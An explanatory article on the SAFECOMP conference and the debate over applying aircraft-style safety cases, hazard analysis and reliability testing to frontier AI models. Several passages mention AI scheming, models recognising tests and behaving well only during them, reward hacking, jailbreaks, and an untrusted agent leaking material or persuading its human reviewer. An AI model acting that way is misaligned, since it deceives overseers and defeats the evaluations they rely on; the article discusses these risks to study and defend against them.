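# SAFECOMP and the debate over safety engineering for frontier AI

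## What SAFECOMP is and how its engineers judge safety

SAFECOMP, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security, is a yearly meeting of engineers and researchers who work on the computers in aircraft, trains, nuclear plants, cars and medical devices, where a failure can kill people. Over several decades, these engineers have developed a way to decide whether such a system is safe enough to use. A newer debate is about whether their approach also suits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and whether it helps with alignment, the problem of making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

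### The conference and its AI workshop

The European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems founded SAFECOMP in 1979 through its technical committee on reliability, safety and security, according to ERCIM News. The first meeting took place in Stuttgart, according to KTH (2025), the Stockholm university that hosted that year's edition. SAFECOMP was not yearly at first, and the second meeting took place three years later, as Bergman (1982) reported in *SAFECOMP82*. Sandro Bologna, one of the founders, wrote on a mailing list for safety engineers that the original idea was for industry and academia to get together and discuss real problems. He added that academics later came to dominate the programme committee (Bologna 2016, *CFP*).

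SAFECOMP is a small conference, with about 200 attendees from over 20 countries in 2025, according to KTH. After a day of workshops, everyone attends a single track of talks. The 45th edition met in Valencia from 22 to 25 September 2026 under the theme "Engineering safe and sustainable computing systems". SafeComp's *Call for Papers* lists "AI-enabled services" among the interconnected systems on which society increasingly depends.

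SAFECOMP has had a workshop on AI safety since 2018, the International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE). It first met on 18 September 2018 in Västerås, Sweden. Its organisers were Huascar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Orlando Avila-García of the IT company Atos, Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. They wanted to bring philosophy and engineering together. The steering committee included safety engineers such as Philip Koopman and people much better known in AI alignment, such as Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy. The call for papers, which Faria (2018), in *WAISE 2018*, passed on to other safety engineers, invited work on "the values alignment problem", reward hacking (an AI system scoring well on its training signal without doing what its designers wanted) and scalable oversight (supervising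 systems whose work people cannot easily check). It also invited work on safety standards, certification and runtime monitoring.

WAISE's 2024 call for papers kept reward hacking and scalable oversight but no longer listed the alignment of values or goals. It also added a new topic, the use of generative AI and large language models as tools for engineering safety-critical systems. Whether the models themselves are safe is a separate question, which few WAISE papers have addressed. *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops* (edited by Törngren, Gallina, Schoitsch and colleagues, 2025) contains nine WAISE papers. One is about protecting language models against jailbreaking, the use of prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Two more apply generative AI to fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) and to finding unsafe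 interactions between a car's functions. The others cover topics such as defective pixels in camera images and missing data in a diabetes predictor.

WAISE met for the ninth time in 2026, as one of eight workshops that SafeComp scheduled for the day before the main conference. Language models also came up in another workshop, on dependable AI in embedded systems. SafeComp's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program* lists a paper on the functional safety of language models in cars, by Shaun Feakins and Ibrahim Habli of York, with two co-authors.

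The main programme suggests that the conference in Valencia gave little attention to general-purpose AI or the safety of frontier models, though paper titles are a crude measure. SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* lists three papers in the session on the safety of AI-based systems. One was about training machine-learning models against formally stated targets, another about how to show that testing has covered the full range of conditions in which an AI system is meant to operate, and the third about editing synthetic driving scenes for autonomous cars. All three concern AI with a known job in a known machine. Of the 23 regular papers, one had foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses) in its title, and it was in a session on hazard analysis. Three of the 30 position papers named language models or general-purpose AI in their titles: one on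 measuring the uncertainty of general-purpose AI in generative tasks, one on extracting information from clinical reports and one on language models as engineering assistants. No title mentioned alignment.

### An autopilot in eight steps

The tradition offers mostly a procedure. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets it out in eight simplified steps, with an aircraft autopilot as the running example. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, were among the first to propose structured safety cases. As early as 1988, Bloomfield and Wolfgang Ehrenberger, one of SAFECOMP's founders, wrote about how to license "intelligent software" for the nuclear industry.

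1. The engineers describe the environment. For an autopilot this takes in the aeroplane and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors (with the ways each can fail, and how often), and the people and other systems that the autopilot deals with. The people are trained pilots, which matters a good deal, since many critical systems are not built for the untrained public.
2. They write the system requirements. These state what effect the autopilot must have on its environment and leave open how it will do so. In altitude-hold mode, for instance, it must keep the aircraft's altitude within a certain range.
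3. They carry out a hazard analysis. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and the analysis is a systematic search for ways in which the system, in its surroundings, could lead to harm. One hazard of an autopilot is that the nose pitches down when nobody has commanded it.
4. They write safety requirements, which constrain what the system may do and how often it may fail. A typical limit is that nobody should expect the failure in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Safety requirements also call for defence in depth, several independent layers of protection. In a civil aircraft no single fault may bring about a catastrophe.
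5. They validate the requirements, by checking that the safety requirements really do remove or reduce every hazard. This tends to send them back to earlier steps. To deal with a fire in the electronics bay they add a fire suppression system, and now they have to ask what happens when the suppression system fails. They go round until nothing new turns up.
6. They write the system specification, which describes how the autopilot will work. If they come across something dangerous while doing so, they report it to the systems engineers, who may add a hazard and reopen step 5.
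7. They build the system and verify it, showing that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. They can do this in advance, by review, testing or mathematical proof, or while the system runs, with a guard: a separate component that checks another component's behaviour and can block it. The more critical the function, the more independent the checkers must be of the developers.
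8. They put together a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Someone with the authority to do so then decides whether the aircraft may enter service.

Steps 5 and 7 have names that are easy to confuse. Verification checks whether the engineers built a system that meets the requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements were right. Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though engineers use quite elementary methods for it: code reviews, static analysis (checking the code without running it) and testing, with very little formal proof. They say investigators have traced all the failures to the validation of requirements, and often from there to a gap in the environment description, the hazard analysis or the organisation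 that did the work.

Their example is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to push the nose down automatically when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor. When the sensor gave a false reading, the software followed its specification and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Testing the code against the specification could not have revealed the problem, because the flaw was in the specification itself. The engineers had not dealt with the likelihood of one faulty sensor, or with the hazard it created.

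The claim is sweeping, and Bloomfield and Rushby list no accidents to support it. It can only apply to accidents caused by the aircraft's own systems, since crews, weather and bad maintenance also bring down aircraft. Verification has such a clean record in aviation because engineers understand how the software works and spend heavily to check it. Nothing in that record suggests that step 7 would go equally well for a component they cannot understand.

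### How safe is safe enough

No autopilot is perfectly safe, so engineers need a measure to decide when to stop making it safer. They use risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a fault that spills coffee once a month may be a smaller risk than one that destroys an aircraft once in a century. The risk that remains after all the chosen measures have been taken is called residual risk, and a named person has to accept it on the record.

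In Britain the usual test for whether a risk is acceptable is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. The word "grossly" favours safety, because a manufacturer must fit a second sensor even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it is likely to prevent. ALARP therefore sets no fixed limit on risk, and it requires more as safety measures get cheaper.

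Aviation also sets numerical limits. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a critical failure with a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour, or less than one in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to establish the rate by flying one aircraft, so engineers have to argue for it from the design. For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby want two judgements from every safety case, how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Someone might be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the limit, meaning they expect such judgements to be wrong one time in twenty.

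They also say engineers cannot decide alone how much risk is acceptable. That is a social and political question, and the answer depends on who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. People put up with far more deaths from cars than from trains or aircraft. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, to publish how it makes such decisions.

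### What a safety case looks like

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. The best-known way of doing so is Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s and a group of industrial and academic users standardised in 2011. A box at the top holds the main claim. Lines run down from it to subclaims, and from those to the evidence. Much simplified, a GSN argument for the autopilot's altitude-hold mode might have these three levels:

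- Claim: the altitude-hold mode is acceptably safe on this type of airliner, with trained pilots.
  - Subclaim: the engineers have found all the hazards of the mode, including an uncommanded pitch-down.
    - Evidence: the hazard analysis, and a review of it by an independent team.
  - Subclaim: the safety requirements remove each hazard or reduce it to an acceptable risk.
    - Evidence: the validation report, with an analysis of what follows from every single sensor fault.
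  - Subclaim: the software satisfies the safety requirements.
    - Evidence: code reviews, static analysis and test results.

This structure lets critics point to the specific box they dispute. Someone reviewing an argument of this kind for MCAS could have gone to the second subclaim, asked for the analysis of a single faulty sensor, and found that the evidence did not support the claim. The wording of the top claim also matters, because engineers can examine "safe on this type of airliner, with trained pilots" but not "safe" alone.

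A tidy diagram can also make its readers complacent, as the Nimrod Review warned after the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of building a safety case. Their version of the method, Assurance 2.0, lets reviewers attach doubts, called "defeaters", to any part of the argument. Whoever writes the case must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk before the case is finished. They must also separate what they measured from what they want to conclude. For example, they may have run a set of tests and found no errors. To conclude that the software has no dangerous behaviour, they also need a theory of why tests of that kind would have exposed any.

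SAFECOMP regularly features work on these methods. Its 2026 programme included a paper on extracting defeaters from accident reports and another by Bloomfield and Rushby on assigning probabilities to Assurance 2.0 arguments.

### The argument over frontier AI

A frontier model fits badly into the eight steps as they stand. Bloomfield and Rushby see two difficulties. First, nobody has strong knowledge of how a system built by machine learning works in a particular instance, which makes specification and verification (steps 6 and 7) hard. Second, steps 1 to 5 depend on the environment in which people will use the system, and the developer of a general-purpose model often does not know that environment because the model goes into many different products.

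People draw three conclusions from this. Some, notably a group of safety engineers at York, think the methods fit frontier AI but that AI developers have so far borrowed only parts of them. Others want engineers to assure the whole system around a model instead of relying on making the model itself safe. They include Bloomfield and Rushby, who find the AI companies' safety frameworks too narrow. Still others think the methods transfer badly to AI, or that a safety case is the wrong thing to ask of an AI company.

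SAFECOMP appears to have taken no official side in the debate, most of which takes place elsewhere, even when the participants also publish at SAFECOMP. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby presented their eight steps in Berkeley in November 2024, at a conference on frontier AI safety frameworks that the UK's AI Safety Institute organised.

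## The view that frontier AI needs the full method

Alignment and AI policy researchers wrote the early proposals for frontier AI safety cases, deliberately borrowing the idea from engineering. Safety researchers at the University of York have since objected that the proposals use too little of the engineering method.

### Why AI researchers wanted safety cases

In early 2024 several people were asking AI developers to show that their models were safe, but nobody had spelled out what would count as showing it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) cites a Californian bill that would have required a "positive safety determination". The paper proposes safety cases as an answer because six industries in the UK already used them. Its version is narrower than an engineer's because it deals only with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The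 safety case has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of use is below a threshold such as 0.1%.

They sort the possible arguments into four kinds, and explain them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is an infant. The AI system could not cause a catastrophe even without any restrictions.
- Control: the robber is in jail. The system might cause a catastrophe if it were free to, but monitoring and other restrictions prevent it.
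- Trustworthiness: the robber does not steal. The system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: the head of the security firm says the diamond is secure. An AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges the system safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. For an inability argument, a red team (testers who play the attacker) lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, then designs harmless stand-in tasks that the model would have to manage first. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of those tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers, and that the model will not gain the ability later. An inability argument can be strong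 evidence about a weak model, but it stops working once a model has the dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness on very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) gave fuller reasons for borrowing from other industries in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Energy and petrochemical companies used to demonstrate safety by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics said the rules did not lead companies to examine the safety of their own systems. Rules would suit frontier AI even less, since nobody knows which ones would make a model safe and any rules would soon be out of date. A safety case leaves the developer, who knows most about the model, to choose and defend the methods. It also makes people write down assumptions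 they would otherwise leave unstated, which helps reviewers find mistakes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) turned the idea into a research programme. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Safety Cases*, argued that safety cases can help companies keep the promises in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will manage severe risks. In the Institute's *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". Among other things, they do not know how to word the top claim, which notation works best or how to put a number on confidence.

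### York's objection

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the results of this work "alignment safety cases" and list 13 papers and company policies as examples. Their main objection is that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but that record was achieved using a whole set of working methods. If AI developers keep the name and format but drop the methods, success in those industries is no longer a reason to expect success with AI.

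This seems right, but it is a matter of degree. Feakins and colleagues accept that every paper on their list draws on safety engineering in some form. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, modelled their framework on failure modes and effects analysis, an established way of working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The record is also less solid than it appears in the argument. Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do, and the work they cite for this is partly Habli's own. The objection therefore depends on which methods are missing and how much they matter.

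**Tests at release.** The most important criticism from Feakins and colleagues at York is that alignment safety cases mostly start too late. They say the developer typically finishes a model, tests it, finds nothing wrong and concludes that it is safe to release. Engineers practise through-life assurance, which means they start the safety argument with the first design and update it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests without a crash are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want the argument for an AI model to include earlier decisions too, such as what to leave out of the training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

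The charge fits Clymer and colleagues fairly well, because their framework leaves out the part before release. They "specifically focus on deployment decisions" and say only that others could adapt the framework to decisions about training. They do cover what happens after release. They want independent auditors to keep monitoring the system and to revoke its certification if new evidence undermines the case.

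It fits Buhl and colleagues less well. They want developers to sketch the safety argument during design, use it to choose safeguards such as data filtering, and collect evidence as they go. After release, developers should check the case against what happens. If the case includes a claim that the model refuses harmful requests at a certain rate, they should measure the actual rate. The Institute's researchers likewise describe engineers consulting an "evolving safety case" while deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests for help with bank theft. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this but find the treatment too brief. Nobody on either side has published a through-life case for a real frontier model that would show how to do it.

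AI developers, unlike aircraft makers, also have a reason to rely on late tests. Engineers decide in advance what an aircraft will be able to do, but AI developers find out much of what a model can do only after training it, so they can hardly make an inability argument any earlier. However, Buhl and colleagues warn that future models may change their behaviour to pass tests, and that safety cases may then need evidence from the training process and from inside the model. That is a better argument for York's position than the comparison with aircraft, because it applies even if AI development never comes to resemble engineering.

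Hilton and colleagues discuss dividing a safety case into components, such as a "pretraining safety case" covering the long first stage of training on broad data. The York authors object that decisions at one stage affect the others, so dividing the case hides problems that appear only when the stages are considered together. They also criticise Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a more capable system needs a more careful organisation around it.

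Some division of the safety case seems unavoidable, because a company deciding whether to start a training run needs an argument before it has a model to test. In 2024, AISI defined a safety case as covering "a particular training or deployment context". The York example also divides its argument into development, deployment and post-deployment, but it puts all three under one top claim, so a reviewer can see whether a change at one stage weakens the evidence at another. Separate cases could do the same, but only if each one included its assumptions about the others.

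**Evidence without an argument.** Arthur Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to add to the risk of cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues also criticise this template, saying that it gives evidence for one claim, "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without an argument linking the two. If the evidence were a set of hacking tasks that the model had failed, a reviewer could still object that they were the wrong tasks, or that the testers had not brought out the model's full abilities.

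Differences in notation do not explain the gap. Buhl and colleagues note that "argument" means different things in different notations, but in Claims, Arguments, Evidence, the notation this template uses, it means the justification that links a claim to a piece of evidence. The gap looks easy to fill, since Clymer and colleagues had already listed most of the premises that an inability argument needs. Unclear wording may be harder to fix. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to work out how much confidence an argument about cyber misuse deserved, but sometimes could not tell exactly what its words meant. They think each kind of misuse will need its own theories to support the argument.

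Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read a "risk case" alongside each safety case, in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Clymer and colleagues did leave out this important history, but the reply does not show that their idea is bad. Feakins and colleagues do not say why the ministry rejected risk cases, and a risk case that replaces the safety case is a different proposal from one that challenges it. Clymer and colleagues wanted to stop reviewers from overlooking dangers that the developer had left out, and Bloomfield and Rushby's defeaters serve much the same purpose.

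Feakins and colleagues also dislike the suggestion that regulators should turn safety cases into "hard standards", because safety cases exist to give developers flexibility and have to change with the system. But the two sides are closer than this suggests. Clymer and colleagues want fixed rules in addition to judgement, as in aviation, where a navigation system must be accurate to within a set distance. Feakins and colleagues suggest that AI might benefit from something like safety integrity levels, the graded targets that engineers set according to how much risk a function has to remove.

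The last disagreement is about which harms count as hazards. Suppose a developer has trained a model towards the wrong goal. The York researchers ask whether this becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars. An engineer would record the hazard first and judge its severity afterwards. Clymer and colleagues deliberately consider only catastrophes, and they say that others may use safety cases for other harms. The drawback of this restriction is that minor incidents can give early warning of a fault that later causes a major one.

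### York's example: help with weapons

To show what they want instead, Feakins and colleagues work through the risk that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They take it in steps:

1. They look for the source of the hazard. The model can give dangerous answers because its training data contained information on these subjects. The developer cannot remove all of it, because there is too much data.
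2. They reduce the risk with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers like the ones they prefer. This does not always work, so some harmful answers still get through.
3. They reduce what is left with deliberative alignment, which trains the model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers.
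4. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

In the example, the developer has to explain why each measure is there and what it leaves undone, which a list of test results does not require. The last step is puzzling. The owner accepts the risk that human feedback, as a side effect of its use as a safety measure, makes the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. But the example leaves out how much risk of weapons misuse remains and who would accept it.

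A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation adds further measures, including filtering the training data, checking users' identities and monitoring the model's answers after release. Its evidence boxes have placeholders where the results should be, such as "X%" for the reduction in harmful answers from filtering and more than "X hours" for the time testers need to get round the written rules. Feakins and colleagues can reasonably leave blanks in an illustration, but filling them in would be the hardest part of the work.

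Even with every blank filled, a reviewer would need to know whether the measures fail together, which is why engineers insist on independent layers. Suppose three measures each stop 90% of dangerous answers. If they fail independently, one dangerous answer in 1,000 gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but if the same jailbreaks defeat all three, one in ten does. Such a shared failure is a real possibility here, since human feedback and deliberative alignment both work by training the same model.

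The diagram also gives no threshold below which the risk counts as "sufficiently controlled". In other industries, engineers can take such limits from established standards, and the York authors count the lack of them among the biggest obstacles for AI. Purely as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues suggested a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths, but they did not claim that anyone could yet demonstrate this.

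Feakins and colleagues discuss only one measured result. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. Feakins and colleagues say a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But to estimate that risk, the developer would also need to know how often situations like those in the tests arise in use and how much harm would follow.

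Habli and six colleagues had already set out a more general approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The researchers want a single safety case to cover the whole system in its social setting, with frontier models as one part, and to weigh safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy.

### Finding hazards with STPA

The York example starts with two preselected hazards, weapons misuse and a model that only pretends to be aligned. A real safety case would need a way to find the others. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) observed that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic method. He proposed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use for aircraft, cars and railways.

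Older methods are mostly used to find parts that might break. STPA is based on the idea that accidents happen when nobody keeps a process within safe limits, which can occur even when every part works as designed. Analysts using STPA look at who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. An invented example, not from Mylius, shows the four stages. Suppose an AI company has a release board whose command is "approve release".

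First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here the loss is injury to members of the public, and the hazard is that the public can use a model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards.

Second, they draw the control structure. The board sends its command to the engineers who put the model online. It receives test reports from the testers and reports of misuse from the staff who monitor the model.

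Third, they ask how the command could be unsafe, checking STPA's four possibilities: someone does not give the command, gives it when it is wrong to do so, gives it at the wrong time, or lets it last too long or end too soon. Fourth, they look for the causes. The table shows one result for each possibility.

| Problem with "approve release" | What happens | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The board holds back a corrected version, and the public goes on using one with a known flaw | The board assumes that waiting is always safer |
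| Wrongly given | The board approves a model that helps with dangerous requests | The testers examined an earlier version |
| Mistimed | The board approves the model before the testers have finished | The company has already announced a launch date |
| Wrong duration | The approval stays in force after engineers connect the model to new tools | Nobody has to tell the board about such changes |

The causes then lead to safety requirements. For instance, every test report must identify the exact version of the model, and an approval must lapse when the model gets new tools. Testing the model would not reveal any of these causes, and most of them could occur even if everyone followed the company's procedures.

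Mylius applied STPA to a scenario from a safety case sketch by Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025). In the scenario, a company does internal research with an AI agent that it does not fully trust, and relies on monitoring and human review to stop the agent from leaking confidential material. Mylius modelled the people, teams and software involved, listed their commands and checked each one against STPA's four ways a command can be unsafe. He then picked four unsafe commands and worked out what could cause each one.

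Several of the causes were human or organisational. The company might delay shutting the agent down because of pressure to finish research, and its security staff might lack the authority to overrule the research managers. The agent might also be able to persuade a human reviewer. Other causes were technical. For example, a safeguard could fail unnoticed because nothing checked whether it had worked. Mylius concluded that the safety case would give more assurance if it addressed such causes.

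The comparison cannot show how much better STPA is than what AI companies do now. Korbak and colleagues did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive, so its gaps are not surprising. Mylius analysed only one of 18 hazards and did not study a real system, and nobody analysed the same scenario by another method. He says that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also left out everything before deployment, so the study does not test York's claim about through-life assurance, although engineers can use STPA from the start of a design.

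STPA could still help with York's complaint about missing arguments, because each stage supplies a level of the safety case. The system is acceptably safe if the company prevents each loss. It prevents a loss by preventing the hazards behind it, and the argument continues down to the unsafe commands, their causes and the measures against them. When something changes, reviewers can trace which claims it affects. Mylius thinks this makes it easier to show that nothing is missing, but the result is only as complete as the list of hazards and the drawing of the control structure. The analysis also covers little of what happens inside the model, which the drawing shows as one more component that gives and receives commands.

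The effort required may be modest. In a trial at Google, two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects that would probably have been enough to prevent at least four major incidents if they had been discovered earlier. Mylius recommends that an AI company start on a similar scale, with one or two people analyzing a single threat, and compare their findings with those of its existing process.

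## The view that engineers should assure the system and not the model

While the York researchers want AI developers to borrow more of the engineering method, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want them to apply it to the system that contains the model, not the model itself. Their two-page position paper for a workshop in São Paulo, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, ends with a call to "stop trying to align AI models" and to build systems that use AI safely. Engineers would treat the model as an untrusted component and build protections around it.

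### A model without a setting

In their 2024 paper setting out the eight steps, Bloomfield and Rushby start from the idea that hazards lie in a system's surroundings. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It judges software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Manufacturers still check the quality of the code, as they do the metal, but good code and good metal are not enough to make an aeroplane safe. Bloomfield and Rushby find that much of the discussion of AI assurance is about this kind of quality.

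A foundation model is not built for one specific system, as aircraft software is, so Bloomfield and Rushby leave the first five steps, from describing the environment to validating the safety requirements, to whoever builds a product on the model. Specification and verification (steps 6 and 7) fail because nobody understands learned behaviour in enough detail. Developers rely instead on red teaming and random testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby think give very low confidence.

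AI companies make up for the missing environment by assuming a worst case of hostile users and catastrophic consequences. Bloomfield and Rushby find this plausible but complain that nobody has explained the choice of cases. Studies of healthcare, law and education have found different hazards from these. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather take some representative uses through the eight steps and see whether the methods work.

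The position paper arranges systems by how much of the work AI does. In a self-driving car, AI may supply only the perception, with conventional engineering around it. The other extreme is a general language model with a prompt and permission to press buttons on a screen. The closer a product is to that extreme, the more its makers tend to rely on protections inside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby expect such protections to be imperfect, because a language model has a huge number of defects that are each rare, and training will not address them all. They conclude that aligning opaque systems is "an intractable problem".

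At two pages, the paper is too short to prove that, and it also calls better internal tuning "welcome and necessary". Its argument supports the narrower claim that nobody should count a model's training as proof of safety when the stakes are high.

### What goes around the model

A guard works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor safe by watching a few flows, temperatures and pressures, without modelling everything inside the core. Similarly, if an AI system proposes a schedule and a conventional checking program accepts it, nobody needs to know how the AI produced it.

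Engineers can also use diversity, which means adding a second component that works differently and comparing the two. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) gives the example of a car on a motorway whose perception system mistakes a picture of a bicycle on the back of a lorry for a real one. A second, rule-based program can overrule the first because one of its rules says that bicycles may not use motorways. Defence in depth stacks several such layers, ideally with a simple conventional device at the bottom, such as an emergency brake.

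The gain from diversity is hard to measure, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence of some increase in reliability over a single version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the increase is much smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are hard for every team, so an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, and the other version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never spoke.

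### The arithmetic of testing

Testing cannot replace understanding a model when serious failures must be extremely rare, because the tests would take too long. If serious failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting that chance to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on λ of about 3/t after t hours without a failure. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for critical failures in aviation, would therefore take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years on one machine.

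Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result from a slightly different question. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will survive another t hours. Giving even odds that it will survive a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that this would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

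Aircraft makers avoid the wait because they know something about the software before they test it. If studying the design has made them 95% confident that it has no faults, then after n hours without failure they can expect about 10n more. They also do not have to cover the aircraft's whole life at once. Testing for 10,000 hours can support the 100,000 hours that the first few aircraft might fly in their first year, and that year's record then supports the next. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, accepts this reasoning only where the initial confidence comes from something other than tests, and nobody has that initial confidence in a frontier model.

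A popular model accumulates hours of use far faster than any aircraft. If a billion people each use it for an hour a week, it reaches 3 billion hours in three weeks. But those hours come after release, so users bear the risk that the test was meant to rule out. Failures may also go unrecorded, because a programmer may never learn that the model's code contained a security hole, and someone who got help with a poison will not report it.

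A model's uses also differ. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and they knew of no way to use a reliability figure from one environment to derive one for another. Three billion hours of homework help would therefore be little evidence of how reliable a model would be in a chemical plant.

Finally, developers keep changing and replacing their models. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and make the program worse by any amount. A good record with earlier products adds only a little confidence in a new one. If n products from the same process have all met the target, they estimate that the next one has a (n+1)/(n+2) chance of meeting it, which is 90% after eight successes.

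Fixing faults as they appear does little to make a system safer if its failures come from a great many rare faults. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from Koopman, in which two systems each suffer one serious failure per million uses. The first has 100 faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses, and the second has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion. After a billion uses, the first system's developers will have seen practically all its faults and can repair them, while the second's will have seen about 1%, and repairing those leaves the system almost as dangerous as before.

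Mass use also makes the aviation limit too lenient. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a billion hours of use a week would bring one catastrophic failure a week on average. Bloomfield and Rushby speculate that threats to humanity's existence might require a limit of 10⁻¹², which at the same level of use means one failure in about 19 years. Milder harms permit a higher failure rate, and they accept that many AI applications need less assurance than an aircraft does, although they find it hard to say which parts of the argument a developer could relax.

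### Assurance 2.0

Since tests alone cannot justify the claims in an assurance case, Bloomfield and Rushby set strict rules for the reasoning around them. In Assurance 2.0, each step should be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. Where a step only makes the claim likely, the people writing the assurance case must say so and show that the remaining doubt is negligible. Their example is the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Bloomfield and Rushby say it is better to argue that the core holds too little fissile material than to calculate that an explosion is very improbable.

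Reviewers' recorded doubts, called defeaters, stay in the file after the writers have refuted them, so that later evaluators can see whether someone has already answered the doubts they have. Writers must also consider how well the evidence fits the opposite claim. One way is to divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a safe model would pass a set of tests 99% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. The ratio is about 10, so a pass is informative. But if the unsafe model can recognise a test and behaves well during it, it also passes 99% of the time. The ratio then falls to 1, and a pass gives no information about whether the model is safe.

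Koopman doubts that anyone can argue deductively about a self-driving car, since nobody can fully predict what happens on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the argument's writers can mark the parts they cannot fully describe, then monitor them or accept them as residual risks. A frontier model would have so many such parts that a deductive argument might add little confidence, though it would at least show reviewers how much the developer does not know.

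### People and institutions as parts of the system

Bloomfield and Rushby warn against drawing a system's boundary around the algorithm alone. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology goes further in his chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which treats an AI system as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) uses that definition to criticise the first full International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts that defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.

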